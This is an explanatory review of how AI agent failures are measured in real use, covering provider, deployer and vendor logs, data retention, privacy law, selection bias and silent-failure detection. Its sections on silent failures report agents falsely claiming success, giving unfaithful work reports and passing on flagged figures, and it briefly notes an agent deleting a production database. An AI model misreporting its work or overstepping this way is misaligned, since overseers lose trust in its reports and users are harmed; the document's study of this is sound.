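# Field data on AI agent failures: scarcity, privacy limits and selection bias

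## What it takes to check a test against real use

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run code, call other software or send messages as well as answer questions. Organisations use agents to write software, handle customer queries and process documents. Researchers test agents in the laboratory, often by breaking something on purpose and watching what the agent does next. Checking whether those tests predict how agents fail at work requires field data, which is evidence from agents doing real work for real users. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say that real-world data on agent failures are scarce and that the infrastructure for reporting failures lags behind the technology.

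### A refund agent and its test

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Reid and colleagues also require a loop in which the system plans a step, acts, observes the result, and repeats.

An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The agent calls an order-lookup tool, which returns the item and its price of $48. The agent then checks the case against the shop's refund policy, sends a refund amount to the payment service, and tells the customer that the money is on its way. The company that supplies the language model is the provider, and the shop, which runs an agent built on that model, is the deployer.

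The stored record of such a run, called a trace or log, includes the instructions, tool calls, tool results and outputs. Its exact contents depend on engineering choices. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of agent records and distinguishes logging hooks inside the agent's own software from interception at a boundary, such as the gateway between the agent and the payment service. A gateway log would hold the payment request and the reply, but probably not the plan that the model wrote beforehand. A log may also omit permissions. If the shop requires a human to approve refunds above $200 and even a detailed trace leaves out that rule, nobody reading it later can tell whether a $300 refund broke it.

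A perturbation test deliberately changes an agent's inputs, tools or surroundings and measures whether it still succeeds. The usual method is to put a layer of software around the tools. In *ReliabilityBench* (2026), that layer randomly chooses at each tool call whether to let the call through, return an error message, or run the tool and alter its response. A tester could make the shop's order lookup time out, or make it return $30 for the $48 lamp with no sign of an error.

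Agents report a problem much more often when a tool returns an explicit error than when it returns a plausible wrong value. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models through 1,920 trials on 24 simulated tasks, including travel booking and stock trading. Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no fault, so the 58.8% overstates how often they caught the actual error. Mazumder and Lia (2026) found a similar pattern in *AgentCheck*, using a tool that records an agent's real tool responses and then re-runs the agent with a response altered. The best of their five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. In most failures, the agent confidently used a wrong tool output rather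 than crashing.

Kraishan tested six models, none of them a current flagship, on simulated tasks rather than in a real shop. What would it take to establish that the refund agent misses about 40% of the wrong prices it encounters in daily use?

### What the comparison needs

The laboratory and the shop must first define "failure" the same way. In Kraishan's data, wrong values are by far the worst disturbance if failure means not flagging the problem. But he also compared the final state of the simulated environment with the state the same model reached on a separate run without faults. By that measure wrong values did almost no damage, since 60.4% of those trials matched, compared with 63.3% when both runs were fault-free. A wrong value that the agent only reads changes what it tells the user but may not change what it does. In the shop, for example, a customer might read that $30 is coming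 and then receive $48. If the laboratory counts false messages and the shop counts wrong payments, their failure rates will differ even if the agent behaves identically in both places.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found a subtler version of the same problem. In its simulated airline desk, a tool was rigged to report that a booking had been changed when it had not. The agent treated the change as real in 101 of 141 runs. All 101 count if the failure is passing on a false report, but only 17 count if the agent must also have had contrary evidence already in view. In 27 of the others the evidence arrived too late, and in 57 it never arrived. Anyone searching the shop's traces for refunds that the payment service confirmed but never paid would first have to choose between those definitions.

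The comparison also needs a count of failures, covered in the next part of this section, and a count of exposures. Exposures are the runs, or the encounters with a given condition, in which a failure could have occurred, and they form the denominator of a failure rate. Testers can count them easily. For example, two of Kraishan's faults take effect only if the agent calls a particular tool, which it did in 71% and 74% of the trials concerned. He knew which trials the fault had missed, so he dropped them and analysed the remaining 1,694. The shop has no list of which runs encountered a given condition.

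A fault rate also needs a stated unit, such as per step or per run. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a test that injects faults with a set probability at each tool step, so longer tasks tend to have more of them. If the probability is 10% per step and the faults are independent, a three-step run has a 27% chance of at least one fault and a ten-step run has a 65% chance.

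Finally, someone has to know which disturbances the deployed agent met, and how often. In laboratory tests, researchers choose the frequency. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), for example, mimics network trouble by rejecting tool calls at random with probability 0.1 or 0.3, settings that were not measured on any network. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentRobustBench* that a disturbance is worth measuring only if it occurs in deployed systems, and they tied each of their 22 types to a bug report on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, or to a peer-reviewed study. These sources are good evidence that the disturbances occur, but they don't establish how often. The benchmark injects runtime errors at a rate of 100%, which is sensible for comparing models but does not show how often these errors occur in deployed systems.

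The frequency can swamp everything else. In symbols, the failure rate that disturbances cause in use is roughly

$$\text{field failure rate} = \sum_d P(\text{run meets } d) \times P(\text{failure} \mid d)$$

where *d* runs over the kinds of disturbance, on the simplifying assumption that a run meets at most one. A perturbation test estimates the second factor. Suppose the refund agent passes on 40% of the wrong prices it meets. If one run in 50 meets a wrong price, 0.8% of all runs fail this way. If one in 5,000 does, the figure is 0.008%, and the test score is the same in both cases. Counting timeouts is feasible, since each one leaves an error in the trace. Wrong prices are nastier: in the laboratory the tester planted the error and knows where it is, while at the shop a trace with $30 in it looks like any other trace.

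### From failure to data point

Suppose the agent really does refund only $30 for the $48 lamp. For that error to count as evidence about agents, someone, perhaps the customer, has to notice it. The logging software must have recorded the relevant steps, the shop must keep the record long enough, and an analyst must get access to it. Someone must then publish the finding, at least as an entry in a table.

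Visibility is the probability that a failure, once it has happened, ends up in the data under analysis. It is the product of the probabilities along the chain, each one conditional on the failure having survived the links before it:

$$V = P(\text{noticed}) \times P(\text{recorded}) \times P(\text{kept}) \times P(\text{accessible}) \times P(\text{published})$$

Multiplying invented but not outlandish values of 0.5, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2 for the five links gives a visibility of 0.0072. Only 72 of 10,000 failures reach the public, even though no single link looks catastrophic. For an analyst inside the shop, visibility is 0.36 because the last two links don't apply.

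The order of the links is a simplification, since an analyst who rereads old traces can find failures that everyone missed at the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) closely examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the trace already held evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. But the runs come from public test collections, so they don't show how often a customer or a clerk would have caught the mistake.

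*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) shows how few public records may be usable. A GitHub search for reports of agent failures returned about 7,000 hits, or 5,313 distinct items. Filtering and cleaning left 995, of which only 467 contained a usable failure. Many of these contained several, for a total of 1,196 failure episodes. Much of the excluded material was irrelevant rather than lost data. By the time of writing, 49 of the 467 items had been deleted or moved.

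Li and colleagues also compared these episodes with 397 failures drawn from the research literature. Planning and reasoning failures stand out in the literature, while execution, tool and infrastructure failures dominate on GitHub. The paper describes these as differences in visibility, not prevalence. That seems right, because a programmer who hits a broken interface files a bug report, while one whose agent planned badly may just rephrase the request. This uneven visibility means that comparing such records with a test's results can easily mislead.

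It also explains why a count of the failures somebody saw is not a rate, which divides failures by exposures. The expected count is exposures times failure rate times visibility. The 72 public failures above could come from a million runs with a 1% failure rate, or from ten million runs with a rate of 0.1%. They could also come from a tenth as many runs with ten times the visibility. If next year's count is 144, agents may be failing more often, running more, or being watched more closely. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed agent incidents, warns that it samples disclosures, not deployed systems or runs, and that none of its counts estimates how common anything is. Its records also differ in size, since a whole malware campaign gets one record however many victims it had.

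### Three places to look

Evidence about the refund agent could come from the provider's logs, the shop's logs, or public records such as incident databases and bug reports.

| Source | What it shows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | Requests to the model and the tool calls it produced, across many customers | Often the link between requests in one run; whether an action took effect; whether the run was real or a test |
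| Deployer logs | Potentially whole runs, which the deployer can match with payments and complaints | Other companies' agents; anything the logging left out; access for outsiders |
| Public records | Failures that somebody disclosed, sometimes with the cause and the fix | Exposures; failures that nobody noticed or disclosed |

Anthropic's study shows what a provider can and cannot see. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface through which customers' software calls the model, but it cannot reliably link separate requests there into one agent session. It could not determine whether the financial trades in the data were executed, and it believes that many apparent thefts of data were security tests. Similarly, the refund agent's provider could see a request to pay $30 without knowing whether the money moved or whether the shop was running a test.

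Raw traces are plentiful, but sets of failures that outsiders can examine, with the exposures attached, are scarce. The reasons Reid and colleagues give mostly concern the end of the chain. General incident databases capture harms only once they are public, companies worry about their reputations, and the dramatic cases get reported, such as a coding agent that deleted a live production database. Nobody collects the subtler failures that companies regularly find in-house. This account is a judgement rather than a measurement, but people who have tried to gather such data describe the same obstacles. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They found successful deployments scarce and company participation limited, because the systems are typically proprietary. They also found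 that 75% of teams use no formal benchmarks and rely on expert feedback or on comparing versions in live use. Many deployed agents may therefore have no laboratory score to check, even if the deployer opened its logs.

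## Who holds the logs and what each holder can see

When the refund agent refunds $30 for the $48 lamp, the provider and the shop each hold part of the record. A monitoring vendor, if the shop pays for one, has timings, error codes and perhaps some of the text. Researchers have none of this unless one of the three shares it.

### The model provider

Anthropic's February 2026 study combined records from its public API and from Claude Code, its own coding agent, because each source is limited. The API carries traffic from thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot see how they build their agents. In Claude Code, Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish, though this covers only one product.

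For the API half, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls at random and analysed each one separately, along with context such as the instructions and the conversation so far. Anthropic might therefore see the refund agent's request to pay $30 and the order lookup that preceded it, but any later action by the agent or complaint from the customer would be in other, unlinked requests.

Claude rated each call for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. It also classified 80% of calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, 73% as having a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% (about 8,000 calls) as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures describe what could go wrong and who might catch it, but they don't count failures.

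Provider logs also mix real work with tests, and Anthropic's labels do not separate the two. One of the riskiest groups of calls, with an average risk of 6.0, involved building hidden backdoors to steal access keys, possibly as a security exercise. This mixing complicates checking laboratory tests against provider logs, because a perturbation test that calls the model through the public API can end up in the same sample as the real work.

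The true share of human involvement could be higher or lower than the 73% estimate. Anthropic can't see human review that happens downstream of the API, so an agent that looks unsupervised may have a clerk who approves every refund. Claude also sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic calls its estimates an upper bound because of these false detections, but that description doesn't account for unseen human review.

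Sampling by call gives extra weight to deployments that make many calls. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent. If a coding run made ten times as many calls as a run in any other field (an invented ratio), half of the calls would come from 9% of the runs. A failure rate per call would then mostly reflect long coding jobs, and the shop's three-call refunds would barely affect it.

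### Why interruptions do not measure failure

Complete Claude Code sessions show when users stop the agent in the middle of its work, but these interruptions are probably an unreliable measure of failure. In Anthropic's data, users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds. The agent is unlikely to fail almost twice as often for more experienced users.

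A change in how people supervise the agent explains the pattern better. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turn on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is above 40%. With automatic approval on, users have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad step, instead of refusing it when asked. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks.

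In a sample of 500,000 interruptions that Claude sorted by cause, at least 19% reflected no fault in the agent. Of all the interruptions, 7% came from users who had enough help to carry on alone, 7% from users who wanted to take the next step themselves, and 5% from users who had changed their requirements. In another 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In the largest group, 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, so this group mixes the agent's mistakes with things the user forgot to mention.

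Users don't interrupt an agent over failures they don't notice. Suppose the agent fails in 10% of turns for both new and experienced users. New users catch a fifth of those failures in time, experienced users catch three fifths, and both groups also interrupt 3% of turns for other reasons. New users would then interrupt 5% of turns and experienced users 9%, which matches the published figures, even though the agent fails equally often for both groups.

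Among Anthropic staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, by Claude's estimate, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. More interventions can mean a more watchful user or a worse agent, and the count alone doesn't distinguish the two.

A provider with full session logs can try to judge success directly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used classifiers to judge whether users achieved what they set out to do, covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people. A stricter measure, verified success, also required hard evidence in the trace, such as passing tests or committed code. Among sessions where the user showed at least intermediate expertise, 91 to 92% were at least partly successful, but only 28 to 33% were verified successes. The difference is not a failure rate, because it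 includes partial successes and sessions that left no hard evidence. Anthropic also could not observe whether anyone went on to use the code, because its record ends with the session.

### The deployer

The shop can match its traces with payments and complaints, so a $30 refund against a $48 order will show up if somebody compares the records. Deployers in other trades may wait much longer to find out about an error. Pan and colleagues interviewed one team whose agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, and the team learns about errors through financial losses or delays for patients. Coding agents are a rare case in which deployers can check the work quickly, by compiling the program and running its tests.

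People do most of the checking. Of the practitioners with deployed agents who answered the question, 74% use human review, 52% use a language model as a judge and 42% use fixed rules, with many combining methods. In some teams, a judge model scores its confidence in each output. The team sends the low-confidence outputs to experts and also reviews a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The sample can turn up errors that nobody suspected, and the team knows how many outputs it sampled, so the company has data on both failures and exposures.

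Five of the 20 interviewed teams also built their own benchmarks. One started from scratch with expert-labelled answers, and four assembled theirs from existing material such as test cases, logs and support tickets. These benchmarks are laboratory tests made partly from field data, but each suits one company's tasks, so other deployers can't easily reuse them.

The sampling limits how far these findings extend. Pan and colleagues recruited interviewees first from teams at large technology companies in their professional network, then more widely. The interviews lasted 30 to 90 minutes and covered 14 systems in production and 6 pilots. They distributed the survey, which had 47 optional questions, through a Berkeley summit, an industry meetup, an online course and social networks. Of 306 valid responses, 86 concerned systems in production or in a pilot, and the main results are based on those.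 Only 31 people answered the question about evaluation methods, so the 74% represents about 23 people. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be roughly 15 percentage points either way.

The sample wasn't random. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, company policy determined who could accept an invitation, and Pan and colleagues expect that the survey over-represents their own contacts. They also set out to study successful systems, so agents that companies tried and withdrew are largely missing, and those may have had the most failures. They present their findings as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They are now pursuing direct audits of deployed systems, which would record what the systems do instead of relying on teams' own reports.

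Strangers recruited for a study are harder to verify than personal contacts, but personal contacts resemble one another. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of software-engineering agents, drew 55 of its 80 valid respondents from Prolific, a research recruitment platform, and the other 25 from LinkedIn and personal networks. The researchers discarded nine other responses because they gave too little evidence that the person had built such an agent.

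### The monitoring vendor

Monitoring vendors can see calls to several providers' models, which no single provider can do. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* draws on records from more than a thousand companies that use its software to monitor their systems. In March 2026, 2% of the model calls in its data returned an error. In almost a third of those errors, nearly 8.4 million, the provider rejected the call because the customer had exceeded its allowance, known as a rate limit. A month earlier, the error rate was 5%, and rate limits caused 60% of the errors.

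The March figures imply a total on the order of a billion calls, so this is a rare case where a large count of failures can be compared with the number of calls made. Testers could use such numbers to choose realistic settings. The rejection rates of 10% and 30% in *AgentCE-Bench*, for instance, are well above Datadog's 2 to 5%. The comparison is loose, because Datadog counted calls to the model and the benchmark disrupts calls to tools. Datadog's rate also more than halved within a month, so it is an unreliable target.

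These are all explicit errors with a status code, so a refund of the wrong amount would not appear among them. A failed call also doesn't necessarily mean a failed run, since the software can often try again. At an error rate of 2% per call, 18% of ten-call runs would have at least one error if errors were independent. But Datadog describes bursts of requests that exhaust a customer's allowance, which would concentrate the errors in fewer runs.

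A monitoring vendor may hold more data than it can use. Datadog based its report on metrics and metadata, and estimated prompt length from character counts to avoid taking in sensitive data. It also warns that its customers take software performance unusually seriously and favour cloud services, which biases every result. Businesses that run agents without monitoring are missing from the data, and they are probably less likely to notice when an agent goes wrong.

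### Retention, contracts and the law

Providers delete much of what they see. By default, OpenAI keeps API abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* also gives 30 days as the standard limit for API traffic, with exceptions. But as of September 2026, the company's technical documentation, *API and data retention*, states that Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default, except for its Fable and Mythos models, which require 30-day retention.

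Approved customers of either company can also sign up for zero data retention, under which the provider stores no prompts or responses after returning the answer. If the refund agent runs under this arrangement, the provider will have no logs of its conversations for researchers to study later.

Anthropic may keep a session's inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag the session, even when the customer has a zero-retention contract. Under such contracts, it also keeps the results of its safety classifiers. But these systems look for misuse, and a shop that accidentally underpays a customer breaks no usage policy, so its trace is unlikely to be among those kept. The records Anthropic keeps longest are therefore a poor source of data on ordinary mistakes.

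Who holds the logs also depends on where the agent runs. If the shop uses Claude Managed Agents, a service that Anthropic hosts, the transcripts persist until the shop deletes them. If it buys the same model through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's agent platform, the cloud company processes the data and becomes a fourth holder. Any retained content stays in that company's environment, so Anthropic can't supply the trace.

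Retention terms became a point of competition in August 2026. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that existing safety checks for zero-retention customers assess each interaction separately and so miss risks that show only across several, as when an agent keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. OpenAI's remedy is to analyse related interactions automatically. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure or under encryption keys the customer controls, and OpenAI staff receive only a limited signal about the type of risk. This may help to catch dangerous behaviour, but it gives failure researchers only the type of risk, without a record of what the agent did. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) notes that the system serves eligible enterprise and API customers, not people on consumer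 ChatGPT plans.

Anthropic, by contrast, had required data retention for its most capable models. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported on 2 September that the company was backing down after complaints from businesses and would "eventually" offer equivalent privacy protections. Anthropic's documentation still listed the 30-day requirement a week later. Whatever the final terms are, commercial pressure favours storing less text.

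Deployers can lose records too. OpenAI keeps its enterprise customers' compliance logs for 30 days, and a customer that wants them for longer must set up continuous downloads before a failure occurs.

Data protection law limits what a holder may do with the logs it still has. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with those purposes. The customer gave the shop her name, her address and a photograph of a broken lamp to get her money back. The regulation allows for scientific research, subject to safeguards, so the shop might be able to share the logs if it justified doing so and removed or protected the personal details. The provider has even less freedom, because Anthropic describes itself as the data processor for its API, and the regulation generally requires a processor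 to act on its customer's instructions.

A full trace also exposes trade secrets such as the shop's instructions to the model, its refund rules and the design of its tools, which a competitor could copy. Both EU and US law protect such information only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so publication would end the protection. Contracts can also restrict how data is used. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of agents retrieved confidential data, and interviewed teams had agreements that stop model providers from training on what users submit, which in one case was medical records. Pan and colleagues collected their own data under confidentiality agreements and published it only in aggregated, de-identified form.

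### What outsiders can use

Researchers without access to these logs can read the analyses that AI companies publish or work with public datasets. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a first attempt at giving outside researchers limited access. Three outside groups each studied their own questions using roughly 250,000 conversations through Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), a tool that returns summaries and counts instead of conversations.

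The sample came only from the Free, Pro and Max plans, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). For Claude Code, it included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Digital Watch's *Anthropic updates Claude's policy with new data training choices* reports that consumers had until 28 September 2025 to choose between allowing training on their conversations and having them deleted within thirty days.

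The gaps in the published analyses fall on different kinds of traffic:

| Traffic left out | Left out of | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Team and Enterprise plans | Anthropic's August 2026 pilot | Much of the work done under company accounts |
| API customers | Anthropic's August 2026 pilot | Agents that deployers build, such as the refund agent |
| Claude Code consumers who had not consented to data use | Anthropic's August 2026 pilot | Perhaps people with more sensitive projects |
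| Non-interactive Claude Code runs | Anthropic's study of expertise | Runs with no user taking part, a substantial share of activity |
| Groups of API calls from too few customers | Anthropic's February 2026 study | Rare and novel uses |
| Companies that do not use the vendor's software | Datadog's report | Agents that may have no monitoring |
| Zero-retention traffic | Any study that relies on stored text | Customers with strict confidentiality needs |

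Unwatched runs and businesses with confidential data are the hardest to find in any of these analyses, and a silent failure in either could do a lot of damage. February's API sample includes business customers, but only as single calls, and the whole coding sessions in the August pilot come only from consumers.

Public datasets avoid the access problem because anyone can read the conversations. The best-known is WildChat, which the Allen Institute for AI built by offering people free use of ChatGPT in exchange for permission to record and publish their chats. People had good reason to take private business elsewhere, and Anthropic notes that the collection leans towards casual and creative use. The outside groups in Anthropic's pilot tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the text, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories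 when applied to Claude conversations. WildChat also records people talking to a chatbot, so it can show false statements and annoyed users but not agent errors such as sending the wrong amount to a payment service.

For agent runs, the nearest public equivalents are collections of coding sessions such as SWE-chat, the source of many of the worked examples in Anthropic's study of expertise. Outsiders can read the user's instructions alongside the agent's actions and check a classifier's labels by hand, which privacy rules prevent them from doing with a provider's own logs. But these collections cover only programming, where tests and compilers expose mistakes soonest, and not settings such as refund desks, insurance offices or hospitals. They can also include only code that somebody was willing to make public.

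## Failures that go unnoticed or are found late

Even with access to every trace, an analyst still has to identify which runs failed. Crashes and error codes are easy to search for, but a silent failure raises no error, and nobody notices or reports it when it happens. Its trace is therefore mixed in with those of successful runs and looks much like them.

### How a bad refund stays hidden

A refund agent may tell a customer that it has paid her when it hasn't. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for such claims in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark that compares the final state of a database with what the task required. Agents failed 895 of the 4,029 retail runs, and in 47% of those failures (about one in ten of all retail runs) the closing message falsely claimed success. Advani sorted the messages by their wording, and a manual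 check of 200 agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

Across all tasks, the share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The share was only 3% in the telecom tasks, perhaps because the simulated customer there could check the result independently. Advani studied only one domain of that kind and treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

Coding agents also misreport their work in real use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 agents' reports of their own work from a random sample of SWE-chat sessions. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the session's records contradicted or did not support. In one, the agent said a list had "infinite scroll", but the code fetched the next page through a "Load more" button. An agent can do a task well and still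 describe it falsely, and some of the unsupported claims may be true, so the 37% is not a rate of failed tasks.

Training may contribute to overclaiming. If a grader gives a lower score when a model reports unfinished work than when it claims to have finished, the model learns to claim that it finished. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests this explanation but does not test it.

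In other runs, the agent describes its actions accurately but acts on a wrong number. For example, the order lookup wrongly returns $30, the agent pays $30, and all the messages and status codes are consistent. Agents in Kraishan's trials flagged this kind of fault least often.

Even when a check detects a failure, the agent may not tell the user. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studied plausible but wrong responses from 15 real services. When a consistency check warned the agent that a result had failed it, the agent still reported the suspect figure in 64.4% of runs. The user would then see only the figure, even though the warning was in the trace.

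An agent that queries business data has many chances to misdescribe what it did. In an example from *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026), a database query includes trial accounts while the agent's explanation says it excluded them. Dashboards that track only speed and error codes don't help much. In six of the seven failure modes in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026), a system metric stays healthy while quality gets worse.

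Tests can also miss security holes. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent frameworks on security-related coding tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 runs, where the code passed its functional checks but still had a security hole. In one case, the agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the unsafe command, and the code passed because the tests used only harmless inputs. Reviewer agents did not stop the confirmed cases. All the frameworks used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so newer agents may do better. The team reviewed by hand only the code that automatic scans had flagged, so it may have missed other holes.

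Retries can also hide faults. Suppose an agent requests a refund for a $48 lamp, the payment service times out, and the agent sends the request again. If only the second request goes through, the run counts as a success and the timeout doesn't appear in any tally of failed runs. If both go through, the customer is refunded $96.

Fallbacks, where software switches to a backup method, have a similar effect. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a weekly review job whose call to a language model failed. The job switched to a crude text filter, presented leftover headings as a review, and recorded that the model had done the work. The output looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks. On another occasion, a model received error messages in place of research notes and turned them into a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a site that hosts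 AI models.

The harm may also come later, or to someone else. If the agent books the lamp refund against another customer's order, the first customer is happy. When the second customer asks for a refund a month later, the agent refuses because his order already shows one. He complains, and the shop checks the trace of his request, which shows that the agent applied the policy correctly. The failure that went unnoticed longest in Wu's system could also do its damage later. Backups to an external disk failed for 60 days, which matters only when somebody needs the backup. The operating system also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the software recorded as normal.

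Finally, the customer may get the error fixed herself or give up. If she writes back about the missing $18 and the agent pays it, the run ends well and may count as a success. If she decides that $18 isn't worth another chat, the trace shows a short, polite conversation with no complaint.

Yang and colleagues followed 286 cases in which a user challenged a false or unsupported claim and the agent admitted the problem. The median repair took three further user turns and about five and a half minutes of agent time. In one case, an agent had passed 225 tests and reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository. The user noticed only because the original request still showed conflicts.

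### What users leave unsaid

Some of the most detailed figures on user feedback come from Amplitude, which sells software for analysing how people use products, including AI agents. Hegde's *What 27,000 AI sessions taught us about how people use agents* reports on 27,410 sessions with Amplitude's own data-analysis agent. Language models scored the sessions between 30 March and 7 April 2026.

The best-known figure from that post, 97.7%, is the share of sessions that received a neutral satisfaction score based on what the user wrote. It is not the share without feedback, because a polite "thanks" after a mediocre answer also counted as neutral. Only 2.2% of sessions showed real delight, and in 0.1% the user openly gave up. Most sessions had no thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to the post, but it gives no figure for that.

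The same scoring classed 7% of sessions, about 1,900, as complete failures, called dead ends. In most of these, the user simply left. Users openly gave up in only about 27 sessions, roughly one for every 70 dead ends, although both counts depend on a language model's judgement. The median dead end lasted under a minute, and dead ends contained less friction than the sessions users rescued.

User repairs change the success rate even more. Amplitude counts 93% of sessions as successes, but in 32% of all sessions the agent succeeded only because the user corrected it. Without those corrections, the success rate would be 61%. A company that looks only at outcomes would report 93%, but results from a laboratory test with no user to correct the agent should be compared with something closer to 61%. Both figures are uncertain. In one of the post's examples, the agent found and fixed its own mistake.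 The post also gives the rescued sessions a 10% failure rate, which seems inconsistent with counting them all as successes.

User ratings are a poor way to detect failures, partly because few users leave them. Newman, in *Why We Created Agent Analytics*, reports that Amplitude's agent passed 76% of its offline tests before launch and later reached an 80% thumbs-up rate. The 80% covers only the sessions that users rated, and the post does not give their number, so it is weak evidence that the test result held up in the field. Amplitude also built its list of failure types from conversations with a thumbs-down, an abandoned thread or a tool error, so a wrong answer that the user accepted would rarely make the list.

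### Searching traces for silent failures

Software can search traces for failures without waiting for a complaint. The reported accuracy is often high, partly because researchers include failures that are fairly easy to notice. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025), Pathak, Kumar and colleagues collected traces from a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant. They labelled a trace as anomalous if it left the expected path, used any agent or tool more than once, or recorded an error. Their best classifier used 16 features, such as the number of steps and the time taken, and was 98% accurate on the first system and 95% on the second.

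Loops and recorded errors are easy to spot from such features. The classifier missed 13 of the 438 anomalies in the stock-market test set. These tended to be short runs that took a wrong path without looping or raising an error, so they most resemble the $30 refund.

Advani used a stricter definition, counting a run as a false success only when the agent claims success and the database shows otherwise. He asked five language models to judge whether the task was complete, and measured how well they ranked false successes above real ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best judge scored 0.64, even when it could see the whole run except the closing message. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. The judges tended to accept confident language as proof that the task was done.

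If a clerk at the shop reads the 10% of runs that Advani's classifier ranks as most suspicious, they will see 72% of the false successes, and half of what they read will be false alarms. With the best judge, they would see 13% of the false successes. But the classifier's score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail, or the reverse, so the shop would need its own labelled examples.

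Advani's judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models probably do better. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that checks each claim in a report against the trace. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found only 60% when they just asked it to look for unfaithful claims. But they tested the detector on coding traces, which contain the files and command results needed to check a claim. If a refund trace shows an order price of $30, nothing else in the trace would reveal that the price was wrong.

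Detectors also face an arithmetic problem in real use, because most runs there succeed. Recall is the share of failures that a detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real failures. If a fraction *π* of runs fail, the detector has recall *r*, and it wrongly flags a fraction *f* of good runs, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}$$

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) applies this to its own detector, which it tested on a collection where 87% of the runs had failed. The formula gives similar results for *Dittany* (2026), a repair system whose developers tested its failure detector on 8,758 runs, more than half of them failures.

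| Detector | Share of test runs that failed | Precision in the test | Precision if 5% of runs fail | Precision if 1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Structural Baselines*, wrongly flagging 10% of good runs | 87% | 97–99% | 25% | 6% |
| *Dittany* | 54% | 88% | 25% | 6% |
| Advani's classifier, flagging 10% of test runs | 7% | 50% | 41% | 12% |

The estimates for *Dittany* and Advani's classifier follow from their published results and assume that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same in the field. Advani's 7% counts only false successes, not runs in which the agent admitted that it had failed or was unclear.

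Suppose the shop handles 10,000 refunds and 1% of them go wrong. The detector in the first row, with a recall of 63%, would catch 63 of the 100 failures and raise 990 false alarms. A clerk would have to read all 1,053 flagged traces to find those 63 failures, and the other 37 would still go unnoticed.

### Weeks or months before anyone finds out

The 22 silent failures Wu describes come from a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs, and all date from April to June 2026. They went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. The system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks kept passing during most of the incidents. A person reading the system's output caught roughly 70% of the failures, through remarks such as "this digest looks shallow".

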